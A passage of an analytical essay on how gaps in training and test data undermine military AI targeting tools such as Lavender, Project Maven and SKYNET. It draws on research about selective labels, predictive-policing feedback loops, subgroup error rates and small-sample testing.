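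A closer look can't settle who counts as an operative, as it could with a mislabelled truck. Another source asked whether the term covers a person who helps Hamas without a salary, or who belonged to it years ago. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that the army sometimes defined operatives more broadly, and that the tool then returned civil defence staff and police officers. Checking the results may not expose this problem. The army reportedly accepted an error rate of about 10% after reviewing a sample, but if the reviewers also used the broader definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

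The training data may also have included too few low-ranking members. B. said that Israel didn't routinely track junior operatives before the war and so didn't know who they were, yet the army wanted Lavender to find them. If B. is right, the known members in the training data probably included too many senior figures, whose phones and habits may not resemble those of a part-time fighter.

The Israeli military denies that any such model exists. Its statement, which the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military says that analysts must independently verify every target, and that it doesn't use AI to identify operatives or predict whether a person is a terrorist, which would mean Lavender has no training data.

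That is hard to reconcile with footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine. In it, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. The lecture makes it much more plausible that the military had a model of this kind, but it doesn't show whose records went into Lavender. The evidence that the ministry employees' records did is still one anonymous source with relevant experience. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military gives access to its systems.

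### Nobody learns the truth about cases left alone

Even a force that keeps every record will not know the truth about many of the cases it recorded. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the name "selective labels problem" to situations where people learn the truth about a case only if somebody acts on it in a particular way. A court, for example, finds out whether a defendant commits a crime on bail only if a judge grants bail.

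D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an application, the company later learned whether the borrower repaid, so it could check whether an AI model would have been right to refuse the loan. When the officer refused an application that the model would have approved, the company had no repayment data to check the model against.

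The missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether the model or the loan officers make fewer mistakes. Suppose the officers refuse 400 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would have approved 150 of those 400. On those 150, the model makes 150 more mistakes than the officers if all of them would have defaulted, and 150 fewer if all would have repaid. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference in error rate is uncertain by 30 percentage points, however many approved loans the company studies.

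Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. In New York City, courts assign bail judges almost at random, so a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used these differences to correct for the unobserved outcomes, and their algorithms became more accurate as well as fairer.

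The method is less useful when experts agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of entering the labelled data. If every analyst dismisses a certain kind of site at a glance, that chance is zero. A new launcher that looks like a water tank could stay out of the data indefinitely, and the analysts' agreement would look like evidence that they were right. People may also base decisions on something they never record, such as a colleague's remark. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data then give only a range of possible answers, unless researchers add assumptions they can't test with those data alone.

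Outcomes are harder to learn for strikes than for loans, because the truth may be missing even for cases on which the force acted. A lender finds out about a default when the payments stop. After a strike on a building, somebody has to establish who was inside, often in a place the attacking force can't safely visit. The Israeli statement mentions investigations of "exceptional incidents" but describes no routine check after every strike. It also explains that commanders judge whether civilian harm would be excessive from what they know before the strike, not from its results. The law judges commanders on the same basis, so a force can complete its legal procedure without learning the results, which a developer would need to know.

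If developers treat unverified strikes as successes, mistaken strikes become training examples of correct ones. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 buildings, 80 of which held only civilians, and investigators confirm eight of those 80 errors. The records will show an error rate of 0.8% instead of the true 8%, and the other 72 buildings will enter the next training set labelled as military targets. No public source shows how often forces train models this way.

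### A tool that directs sensors collects more of what it already finds

These gaps can grow once people use a tool to help decide where to look. The best studies of this come from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers on those patrols then add to the records.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested an algorithm from PredPol, a large American vendor, on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The algorithm sent patrols mainly to places already over-represented in the police data. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more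 crime wherever the software sent them, and fed these extra crimes back in. The algorithm became steadily more confident that most crime happened in the places it had selected.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives figures that can illustrate such a loop. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. The paper estimates that 3.69 new incidents a day happen in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so a fair split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. Suppose one patrol visits one area a day and finds only what happens there. The software divides the visits according to its records, and after each round of 180 days it keeps only the records from that round.

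1. The first area has 61.6% of the old records, so the patrol spends 111 days there and finds about 409 incidents. It finds 195 in its 69 days in the second area. The first area's share of the records rises to 67.8%.
2. The patrol now spends 122 days in the first area and finds 450 incidents, against 164 in the second. The share rises to 73.3%.
3. With 132 days in the first area, the patrol finds 487 incidents there and 135 in the second. The share reaches 78.3%, although the amount of crime in each area hasn't changed.

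The total number of incidents found also rises from 604 in the first round to 622 in the third. A police chief who judged the software by that total would think it was improving.

Ensign and colleagues prove that their basic model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime, even if the true rates are as close as 11% and 10%. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, and the software never detects that the areas are the same. Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the patrol went. When discovered and reported crimes are weighted equally, the formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to its fair share but still too high.

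These findings all come from simulations. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac didn't study PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because companies refuse to release raw data. Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records with health surveys. She added that the loop doesn't depend on those survey estimates, since even representative records become unrepresentative once the software directs patrols. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm, its predictions varied widely from run to run instead of settling on one area, so the progression described above probably makes the effect look more regular than it is.

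Records from real cities support the first link in the loop, that police find more crime where they look more. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on New York, where arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. This roughly twentyfold increase was surely larger than any rise in drug use.

Like the patrol, a drone that flies where a tool predicts launchers collects data mainly where the tool already expects to find them. JINSA describes a "positive feedback loop" in the 2021 fighting, in which aircraft, drones and tanks already on operations collected new information as Hamas reacted. This allowed the military to generate several hundred more targets in days, a process that could previously have taken a year. JINSA presents this purely as a success, and it may have been one for familiar kinds of target.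 But the sensors gathered data around existing operations, so they would have collected much less from a district that the first target list left out.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the model unchanged. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the department should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the fair split. A military version would need a log of the area every sensor covered, including on flights that found nothing. It would also need to account for concealment, since a launcher under trees is harder to find than one in the open even if drones pass over both equally often. The correction can't help with a valley that no drone has visited, because there are no records to correct.

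## How badly do these tools fail outside their training data, and why do tests miss it?

Maven's detectors were trained mostly on desert video, and the US military then used them in the Philippines and Ukraine. Their performance there is the best-known field evidence on gaps in training data, but most of that evidence comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, and no test report has been published. Open experiments on satellite and radar images show similar drops in performance under conditions anyone can check. They also help explain why ordinary tests give so little warning of these failures.

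### Maven's accuracy by terrain

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at about 70%. In the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China, because the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The detectors failed on snow and on tanks. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no help in judging whether a strike had worked. The scores recovered after vendors retrained the models on new images, but retraining took time in the opening phase of a war.

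None of these accounts defines "accuracy", which matters because the same figure can describe different failures. Suppose a valley holds 100 vehicles. One detector marks 30 of them and nothing else, so it has 30% recall and misses 70 vehicles. Another marks 90 of them, along with 210 rocks and sheds, so it has 30% precision and leaves an analyst 210 false boxes to clear. A briefing might describe either detector as 30% accurate. Manson says the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines, which suggests that low recall was the main problem there.

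The same ambiguity may explain two conflicting accounts of Maven's first trials. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, after a week, the first detector could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. These accounts can both be true, because a detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and adds 100 false boxes has 80% recall, yet 56% of its boxes are wrong.

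Whatever the 80% measured, the tool was of little use to the analysts in Somalia. Manson described the problem to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The model judged each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it. In Afghanistan the next year, it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

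An effort to collect images of Chinese vessels began in 2023 but has not solved the problem at sea. A detector trained on those images could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was not where anyone would want it. On a small drone boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. Adding thousands more pictures of destroyers to the training data would do little to prevent this unless some were taken through a wet lens.

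Kraus warns that Manson's sources may have given her a curated view of the programme. This casts more doubt on the success stories than on the failures, since the people who built Maven had little to gain by inventing a collapse in Ukraine. The collapse is credible, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy because they may have remembered the low point as lower than it was to make the recovery more impressive.

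### Maven against human analysts

A low score is hard to judge unless we know how well people do on the same images. The usual comparison comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg story. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises the story as reporting that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven was less accurate outside deserts.

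The summary doesn't give the number of objects, the terrain, or how long the analysts had. An analyst with ten minutes per image will do better than one with ten seconds. If the two sides looked at different images, the 24-point gap could partly reflect one side having easier images. The gap could also be luck if each side saw only 20 vehicles, though that would be very unlikely with 100 each.

Even a comparison this rough was unusual. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to work out how accurate its algorithms were, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. Without one, nobody can tell whether a 30% score in snow is due to a poor model or hard images.

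Maven's defenders also object to the comparison itself. They argue that algorithms can search territory that no human team could cover and pass what they find to a person for checking. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. During one raid, an algorithm also spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in under a second.

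The shepherd example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that marks almost everything would also have marked him at once. The result means little without the number of false boxes on the same video. The argument from scale is stronger. Suppose an area contains 100 evenly spaced launchers and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the images. If they spot 84% of the launchers in those images, they find about eight. A tool that searches every image finds 30 launchers if it detects 30% of them, and ten if it detects only 10%. But analysts don't search at random. If they chose the likeliest tenth of the area and half the launchers were there, they would find 42.

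The tool's advantage also depends on somebody checking what it finds. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres yields 10,000 incorrect detections. One analyst spending five seconds on each would need about 14 hours to dismiss them, plus time to review the real ones. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions of detections a day across the whole system.

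A second pass on another day would find some of the 70 launchers the tool missed if the misses were random, but the tool will probably miss them again if they were all parked in snow. Analysts who have examined a tenth of an area know that they haven't seen the rest. Once the tool has processed the whole area, the unmarked parts can look as if someone had searched them and found nothing.

### The Air Force program that was "confidently wrong"

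In Maven's case, operators could at least see that something was wrong. A test that the US Air Force described in 2021 suggests that a tool's own confidence scores may not reveal a failure. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%.

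If the model's typical confidence score was 90%, a user would have expected about ten errors in every 100 answers but got about 75. Raising the alert threshold to 0.8 would have removed few of these errors, since an unfamiliar view can make both a model's answer and its score wrong.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The article also cites Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, who calls models "brittle" when they learn from too many images of one type or from one vantage point. A car company can send out more vehicles to photograph pedestrians from every side, but an air force may have plenty of overhead images and very few from other angles, and it can't ask Russia or China to let it photograph their missiles.

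The public evidence for this test is one general's remarks. He didn't say how many trials there were, and his phrase "maybe about" suggests he was quoting from memory. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the angle, which is usually blamed for the failure, may not be the only cause. Retellings have also made the result sound firmer. Military Times says the result came "in real conditions", while Defense One describes a test of an experimental program.

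### Open tests on satellite and radar images

WILDS, a collection of public data sets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020, lets researchers study the same problem with better controls. In each data set, the training and test conditions differ by design. One contains satellite images from around the world, and the model has to classify each image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a hospital or an airport. The training images date from before 2013, and the main test images from 2016 onwards.

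The researchers also held back some images from the training years, as developers usually do. They scored the model on both sets, overall and in each of five regions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|---|
| From the same years as the training images | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| From 2016 onwards | 53.0% | 32.3% |

On images from the training years, the model's accuracy in its worst region was barely below average, so a developer who tested only on those years could have reported that it worked about equally well everywhere. On later images, accuracy was only 32.3% in Africa, the worst region, while the other regions together averaged about 56%. Only 2% of the training images came from Africa, but the model had handled every region in the earlier period, so it took both scarce training data and a change of period to produce the failure.

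The model in this experiment was small by current standards. Later models, first trained on hundreds of millions of web images, have scored higher both on average and in the worst region, but a large gap remains between the two scores. The task also differs from Maven's because the model classifies whole scenes rather than finding vehicles within them. WILDS therefore can't confirm Manson's percentages, but it does show, with public data, that accuracy can fall to roughly half in one region while the average drops by only a few points.

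Radar researchers have long used a test that is too easy. In the usual experiment with MSTAR, a set of 1990s US radar images of military vehicles, the radar was angled down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. Sizhe Chen, Haipeng Wang and colleagues reported 99% accuracy on it in 2016. The two-degree change is tiny compared with the one in the Air Force test, and much of the scenery stays the same, so a model can still use the ground around a vehicle to identify it.

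In 2025, Yongxiang Liu, Weijie Li and colleagues released ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese radar collection with more than 190,000 images of 40 types of vehicle. It has separate tests for a new scene, a new downward angle, a new side of the vehicle, and a change in the radar's frequency band or polarisation, so developers can tell which change made a detector fail. Nobody could do that after the Air Force's test. The vehicles are civilian, however, so good results wouldn't show that a detector can recognise a missile launcher.

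### Test sets share the gaps of training sets

Developers usually make a test set by collecting images, labelling them, and setting aside a random fifth or so. This helps them detect a model that has only memorised its training images. But the training and test images come from the same places, seasons and sensors. If nobody photographed a launcher in snow, the test set will have no launchers in snow, and the test score won't show whether the model misses them.

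A random split produces an even easier test when the data is video. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one goes into training and the other into the test, the model can score well by memorizing the scene. Splitting by flight or by location gives a more realistic test and usually a lower score, as it did with the camera traps in the American Southwest.

Training and test labels can also contain the same errors. If annotators labelled some unusual launchers "truck" in both sets, the test will count that answer as correct and penalise a better model that recognises the launchers.

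Field exercises help only to the extent that they differ from the training conditions. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes a 2024 Bloomberg story about a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite pictures and picked out a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed it before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Such an exercise is a good check on whether the messages reach the right people, but finding one tank on a summer evening in North Carolina is very little evidence that the program can find tanks in a Ukrainian winter.

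Repeated exercises reveal more failures because conditions change between them. CSET reports that soldiers in the same corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. This was a success for the corps, which ran exercises on a 90-day cycle with engineers at hand, but the soldiers found the weakness because the weather happened to change over the course of the exercises. Manson told Hendrix that users need to work through the worst cases in advance, but "too often those worst case scenarios are learned in the field".

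### Averages hide small groups

Even if a test set contains the difficult cases, a single average can hide a model's failures on them. Africa supplied 12% of the later satellite images in WILDS. If it had supplied only 2%, as in the training data, the average accuracy would have been about 55% instead of 53%, even though the model would have done just as badly on the African images.

*Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, is the best-known demonstration. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin type.

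| Program | Error, all faces | Error, lighter-skinned men | Error, darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of these portraits, enough to affect the average, but only 4.4% of one of the older test sets. At that share, IBM's 34.7% error rate for this group would have added 1.5 percentage points to the overall figure. Looking at sex alone or skin type alone would also have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. For detectors, the equivalent might be a model that works with snow and with camouflage nets but not with a net covered in snow.

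Face recognition software, which matches one photograph to another, has been tested on a larger scale. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million images. False matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Missed matches, in which it fails to recognise someone, varied much less. A buyer who asked only about missed matches would have overlooked most of the difference between groups.

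NIST's results also suggest that training data is one cause. Many algorithms produced high rates of false matches for East Asian faces, but some algorithms from Chinese developers did not. NIST had no access to the training data, so it couldn't confirm this explanation. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no measurable difference in false matches between groups, so the problem was not universal. NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes their error rates by sex, age and region of birth, so a buyer can check a particular product instead of relying on the 2019 ranges.

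These comparisons work because the testers knew which groups to compare. Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues examined a harder case in a 2020 paper on "hidden stratification", in which a label covers several subgroups that nobody has recorded. They looked at a model that detects a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many patients in the data set had already been treated, and their X-rays showed the tube that doctors insert to drain the air.

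The researchers scored the model by the chance that it ranked a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without one. The result for patients without a tube matters more, because a patient with a tube already has a doctor who knows about the collapsed lung.

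To find this, somebody with medical training had to look at the images and record which ones showed a tube. The data set had no label for tubes, so no automatic report could have broken the results down that way. A military detector may have a similar weakness. If most labelled launchers come from sites that analysts already knew about, the images may also show tracks, earthworks and support vehicles. A good average may then hide poor results on a lone launcher at a new site, and a tester would have to think of that possibility before checking it.

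### How many trials are enough?

Breaking results down by subgroup may leave only a few cases in each one. If a detector finds all 30 launchers in a test, for example, 30 cases are still too few to show that it almost never misses one.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all of n launchers is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit for p, testers usually look for the miss rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

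(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* With 30 launchers and no misses, the limit is 3/30, or 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). To lower the limit to 1%, the detector would have to find about 300 launchers in a row.

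Such a test takes a lot of work when the object is rare. The table shows how many ordinary images testers would need to examine, on average, to find enough launchers.

| Launchers tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Images needed if 2% show a launcher | Images needed if 0.2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 100 | about 3% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 15,000 | 150,000 |

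The numbers apply to each subgroup separately. If one launcher in ten stands in snow, a random sample would need about 3,000 launchers to include 300 in snow. Testers would do better to seek out snow images and report that result by itself. If the detector misses once, it needs about 470 trials rather than 300 to support the same 1% limit.

A detector that misses one launcher in 20 will find every launcher in a 30-launcher test about a fifth of the time. If a buyer tests many detectors and keeps the ones with perfect records, some of those records will be luck. Maven went from more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If 1,500 detectors that each miss one launcher in 20 were tested on 30 launchers, about 320 would find them all. Many of those 320 would miss a launcher in a second test on new images.

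The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the tool will be used on. Three hundred frames of one parked launcher are closer to one trial than to 300. And a test on 300 launchers in the desert sets no upper limit on the miss rate in snow.

### What does NGA's accreditation check?

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has begun to set a standard for such testing. In August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. He linked it to the danger of striking the wrong thing, and said good models matter because correct identification may decide whether the country later has to apologise (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*). Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling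 competition* (2024) quotes him as wanting anyone who touches the agency's code to understand "that we're staying principled".

According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's model development and test procedures. A good reviewer could catch several of the faults above, such as near-identical frames in the training and test sets, or a perfect score based on 30 launchers. But a developer can follow sound procedures on an image collection with no snow. The announcement gives no pass mark and doesn't mention separate results by terrain, season or sensor angle, so a buyer can't infer from it that an accredited detector works in a particular place.

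More detail may be in the model card, which normally describes a model's purpose, training data and performance. Whitworth said in May 2025 that the agency had developed criteria for its own version. By then it had accredited two models, one that NGA Maven uses and one from another intelligence agency. He invited others to apply and promised a process less burdensome than the usual security approval for government software.

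At a conference in May 2026, the agency publicised an accreditation campaign for companies' computer-vision models that would run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* explains that companies go through a 90-day process, and those that pass could gain an advantage in competing for contracts because buyers will regard their models as vetted for operational use. The agency's wider AI framework was still unfinished that month, its new director said in Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

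Under both Whitworth's invitation and the 2026 campaign, developers apply for accreditation. CSIS notes that the Maven Smart System can display detections from outside software. Boxes from accredited and unaccredited models could therefore appear on the same map, and an analyst would need to know which model drew each one.

Models also change faster than a 90-day review can follow. Whitworth's speech describes GAMBLER, a field system that lets troops train a new detector for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. That could be very useful to a unit that arrives in snow with a model trained on desert images. But the unit would have only a few days' worth of images to test the new detector on, and would probably be using it long before an accreditor saw it.

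## How does a gap in the data distort a recommendation?

A commander rarely sees a model's raw output. Analysts first reject false alarms, then software ranks the remaining detections, and staff turn the ranking into a plan. Each step relies on what the detector marked, so a launcher it missed is also left out of the plan, and some steps make the gap larger.

### From a missed launcher to the commander's list

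Suppose a detector examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. Eighty are an old type with many training examples, and 20 are a new type with very few. The detector finds 90% of the old type and 30% of the new one, and it wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles as launchers.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old type of launcher | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| New type of launcher | 6 | 14 | 20 |
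| Other vehicles | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,077 | 98,923 | 100,000 |

The list contains 78 launchers and 999 false alarms, so its precision is about 7%. The overall recall of 78% does not show that the new type makes up only 20% of the launchers but 14 of the 22 that the detector missed.

Suppose that analysts check all 1,077 entries and make no mistakes. The commander receives a list of 78 confirmed launchers, six of them of the new type. The new type therefore appears to make up 8% of the enemy's launchers, when it really makes up 20%. A careful staff would allow for some misses, but if the developer had tested the detector mostly on the old type and reported 90% recall, the staff would divide 78 by 0.9 and estimate about 87 launchers, with nine still hidden. In fact 22 are hidden. For the new type alone, the same method gives about seven launchers instead of 20.

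The error can then reverse a ranking. Suppose one valley holds ten launchers of the old type and another holds all twenty of the new type. The detector finds nine in the first valley and six in the second, so a tool that ranks valleys by the number of launchers found will recommend striking the first, even though it has half as many launchers.

Shortening the list can make the detector miss more launchers, especially those of the new type. Analysts who have to reject 999 false alarms will probably ask for a higher threshold. Suppose the developer raises it and the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%. Recall falls from 90% to 80% for the old type, but from 30% to 5% for the new type, because most of the new launchers that the detector had found were only just above the old threshold. The list now has about 165 entries, of which 65 are launchers, so precision has risen from 7% to 39%. The analysts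 will welcome this improvement, but they have no way of noticing that only one of the 65 launchers is of the new type.

Newer tools also draft the plan. In the war with Iran, Maven generated courses of action for strike units, including attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A language model that plans a route from the list above may send aircraft past launchers that aren't on it, however well it reasons. It can also make mistakes of its own. In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, software from several vendors drafted options for battle managers. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can — but some of them are wrong* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that the software took seconds where people took minutes, but that some options wouldn't have worked, for example because they relied on a sensor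 unsuited to the weather. In a later round, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's options viable, compared with 48% of those people wrote unaided. The Air Force hasn't published what the tools learned from, so outsiders can't tell whether the sensor mistake came from a gap in training data. A viability score also doesn't test whether the scenario's list of threats is complete, so it wouldn't reveal a launcher missing from a real list.

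### SKYNET's 0.008%

The same arithmetic applies to SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan, according to NSA slides The Intercept published in 2015. The model used features such as how a phone's owner travelled and whom they called. The NSA had only seven known couriers, so it trained the model on six and checked whether it could pick out the seventh. The phones of 100,000 random people stood in for innocent users.

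The slides give false alarm rates for a threshold at which the model misses half of the couriers. The first version had a rate of 0.18%. The NSA then added phone numbers from its own intelligence reports to the training data, and the rate fell to 0.008%. The slides don't give the number of couriers, so the table uses an assumed total of 1,000.

| False alarm rate | Couriers found | False alarms among 55 million phones | Precision |
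|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

The extra training data removed more than nine-tenths of the false alarms, but about nine in ten of the phones on the list would still belong to innocent people. If there were only 100 couriers, the share would be 99 in 100.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because the test includes only seven couriers. If a model finds three or four of the seven, its true miss rate could easily be 20% or 80%. Seven people also can't represent all the ways of carrying a message. A courier who left their phone at home, or who lived next door to the recipient, might look nothing like the known seven.

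The slides show a high score for Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and label him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied it, and if he was telling the truth, the score was a false alarm. He travelled to interview militant leaders for his job, so his phone would have moved much as a courier's does. A random sample of 100,000 phones would contain few journalists like him, if any, so the model had little data from which to learn to tell them from couriers. The Israeli military's missing records of rejected targets would cause the same problem.

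### Lavender's 10%

Lavender, the Israeli tool described by +972 Magazine's sources, has a reported error rate of 10%. This isn't comparable to SKYNET's 0.008%, which is over a thousand times smaller, because the two figures measure different things. Lavender's is the share of people on its list who didn't belong there, so its precision was 90%, while SKYNET's is the share of innocent people who ended up on its list.

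According to +972 Magazine, Lavender at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. If 10% were errors, up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so the false alarm rate, calculated the same way as SKYNET's, would be under 0.2%. An official could quote either percentage for the same list.

The 10% error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. With a sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The average could also hide a group for whom the tool was nearly always wrong. +972 Magazine's sources said the errors included people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If such people made up 4% of the list and none were militants, they would account for 1,480 errors, or 40% of the total. A sample of 300 would include about 12 of them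 among 30 errors, and reviewers who only counted errors would not see what the 12 had in common.

Sources also told +972 Magazine that the army moved the threshold according to how many targets it wanted. A single error rate can't describe a list that keeps changing length. For example, if 10% of the whole list were misidentified but only 5% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were, the rate among the other 17,000 would be about 16%. The 10% also covers only people on the list, so it doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed, including the junior ones whom Israel hadn't tracked before the war.

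The Israeli military denies using such a model to identify militants. If that is true, these figures describe something that didn't happen.

### "The score only starts an inquiry"

Defenders of these programs answer that nobody acts on a score alone. Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued in Ars Technica in 2016 that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the slides don't show this. The slides describe a search for couriers, and an agency that finds a courier has good reason to follow that person to someone more important.

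Robbins was right about the slides, which contain no evidence that a high score led to a strike. Arithmetic also supports the reply. Suppose investigators look into all 4,900 phones in the second row of the table, keep the 500 couriers and correctly reject 95% of the others. That leaves 220 false alarms and raises precision from 10% to 69%. Looking into 4,900 phones is a lot of work, but far less than searching 55 million, so a list can be a good starting point even when most of its entries are wrong.

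The inquiry helps more if it brings in new evidence. An investigator who looks again at Zaidan's travel will find it just as suspicious. Looking up his job should help more, but the NSA had apparently done that, because the same slide that labeled him a member of al-Qaeda also listed Al Jazeera as his employer.

Whether an analyst catches a mistake also depends on time. The Israeli military says its analysts must verify each target independently. +972 Magazine's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. This check would catch women listed by mistake, but not a man flagged because he had bought a second-hand phone.

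Even in an excellent inquiry, analysts start from the list of what the detector marked. In the launcher example, they can remove the 999 false alarms, but they have no reason to open the file on any of the 14 new launchers the detector missed.

### A correct detection with the wrong meaning

A detector can also identify an object correctly and still mislead, because its labels don't cover what the user needs to know. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

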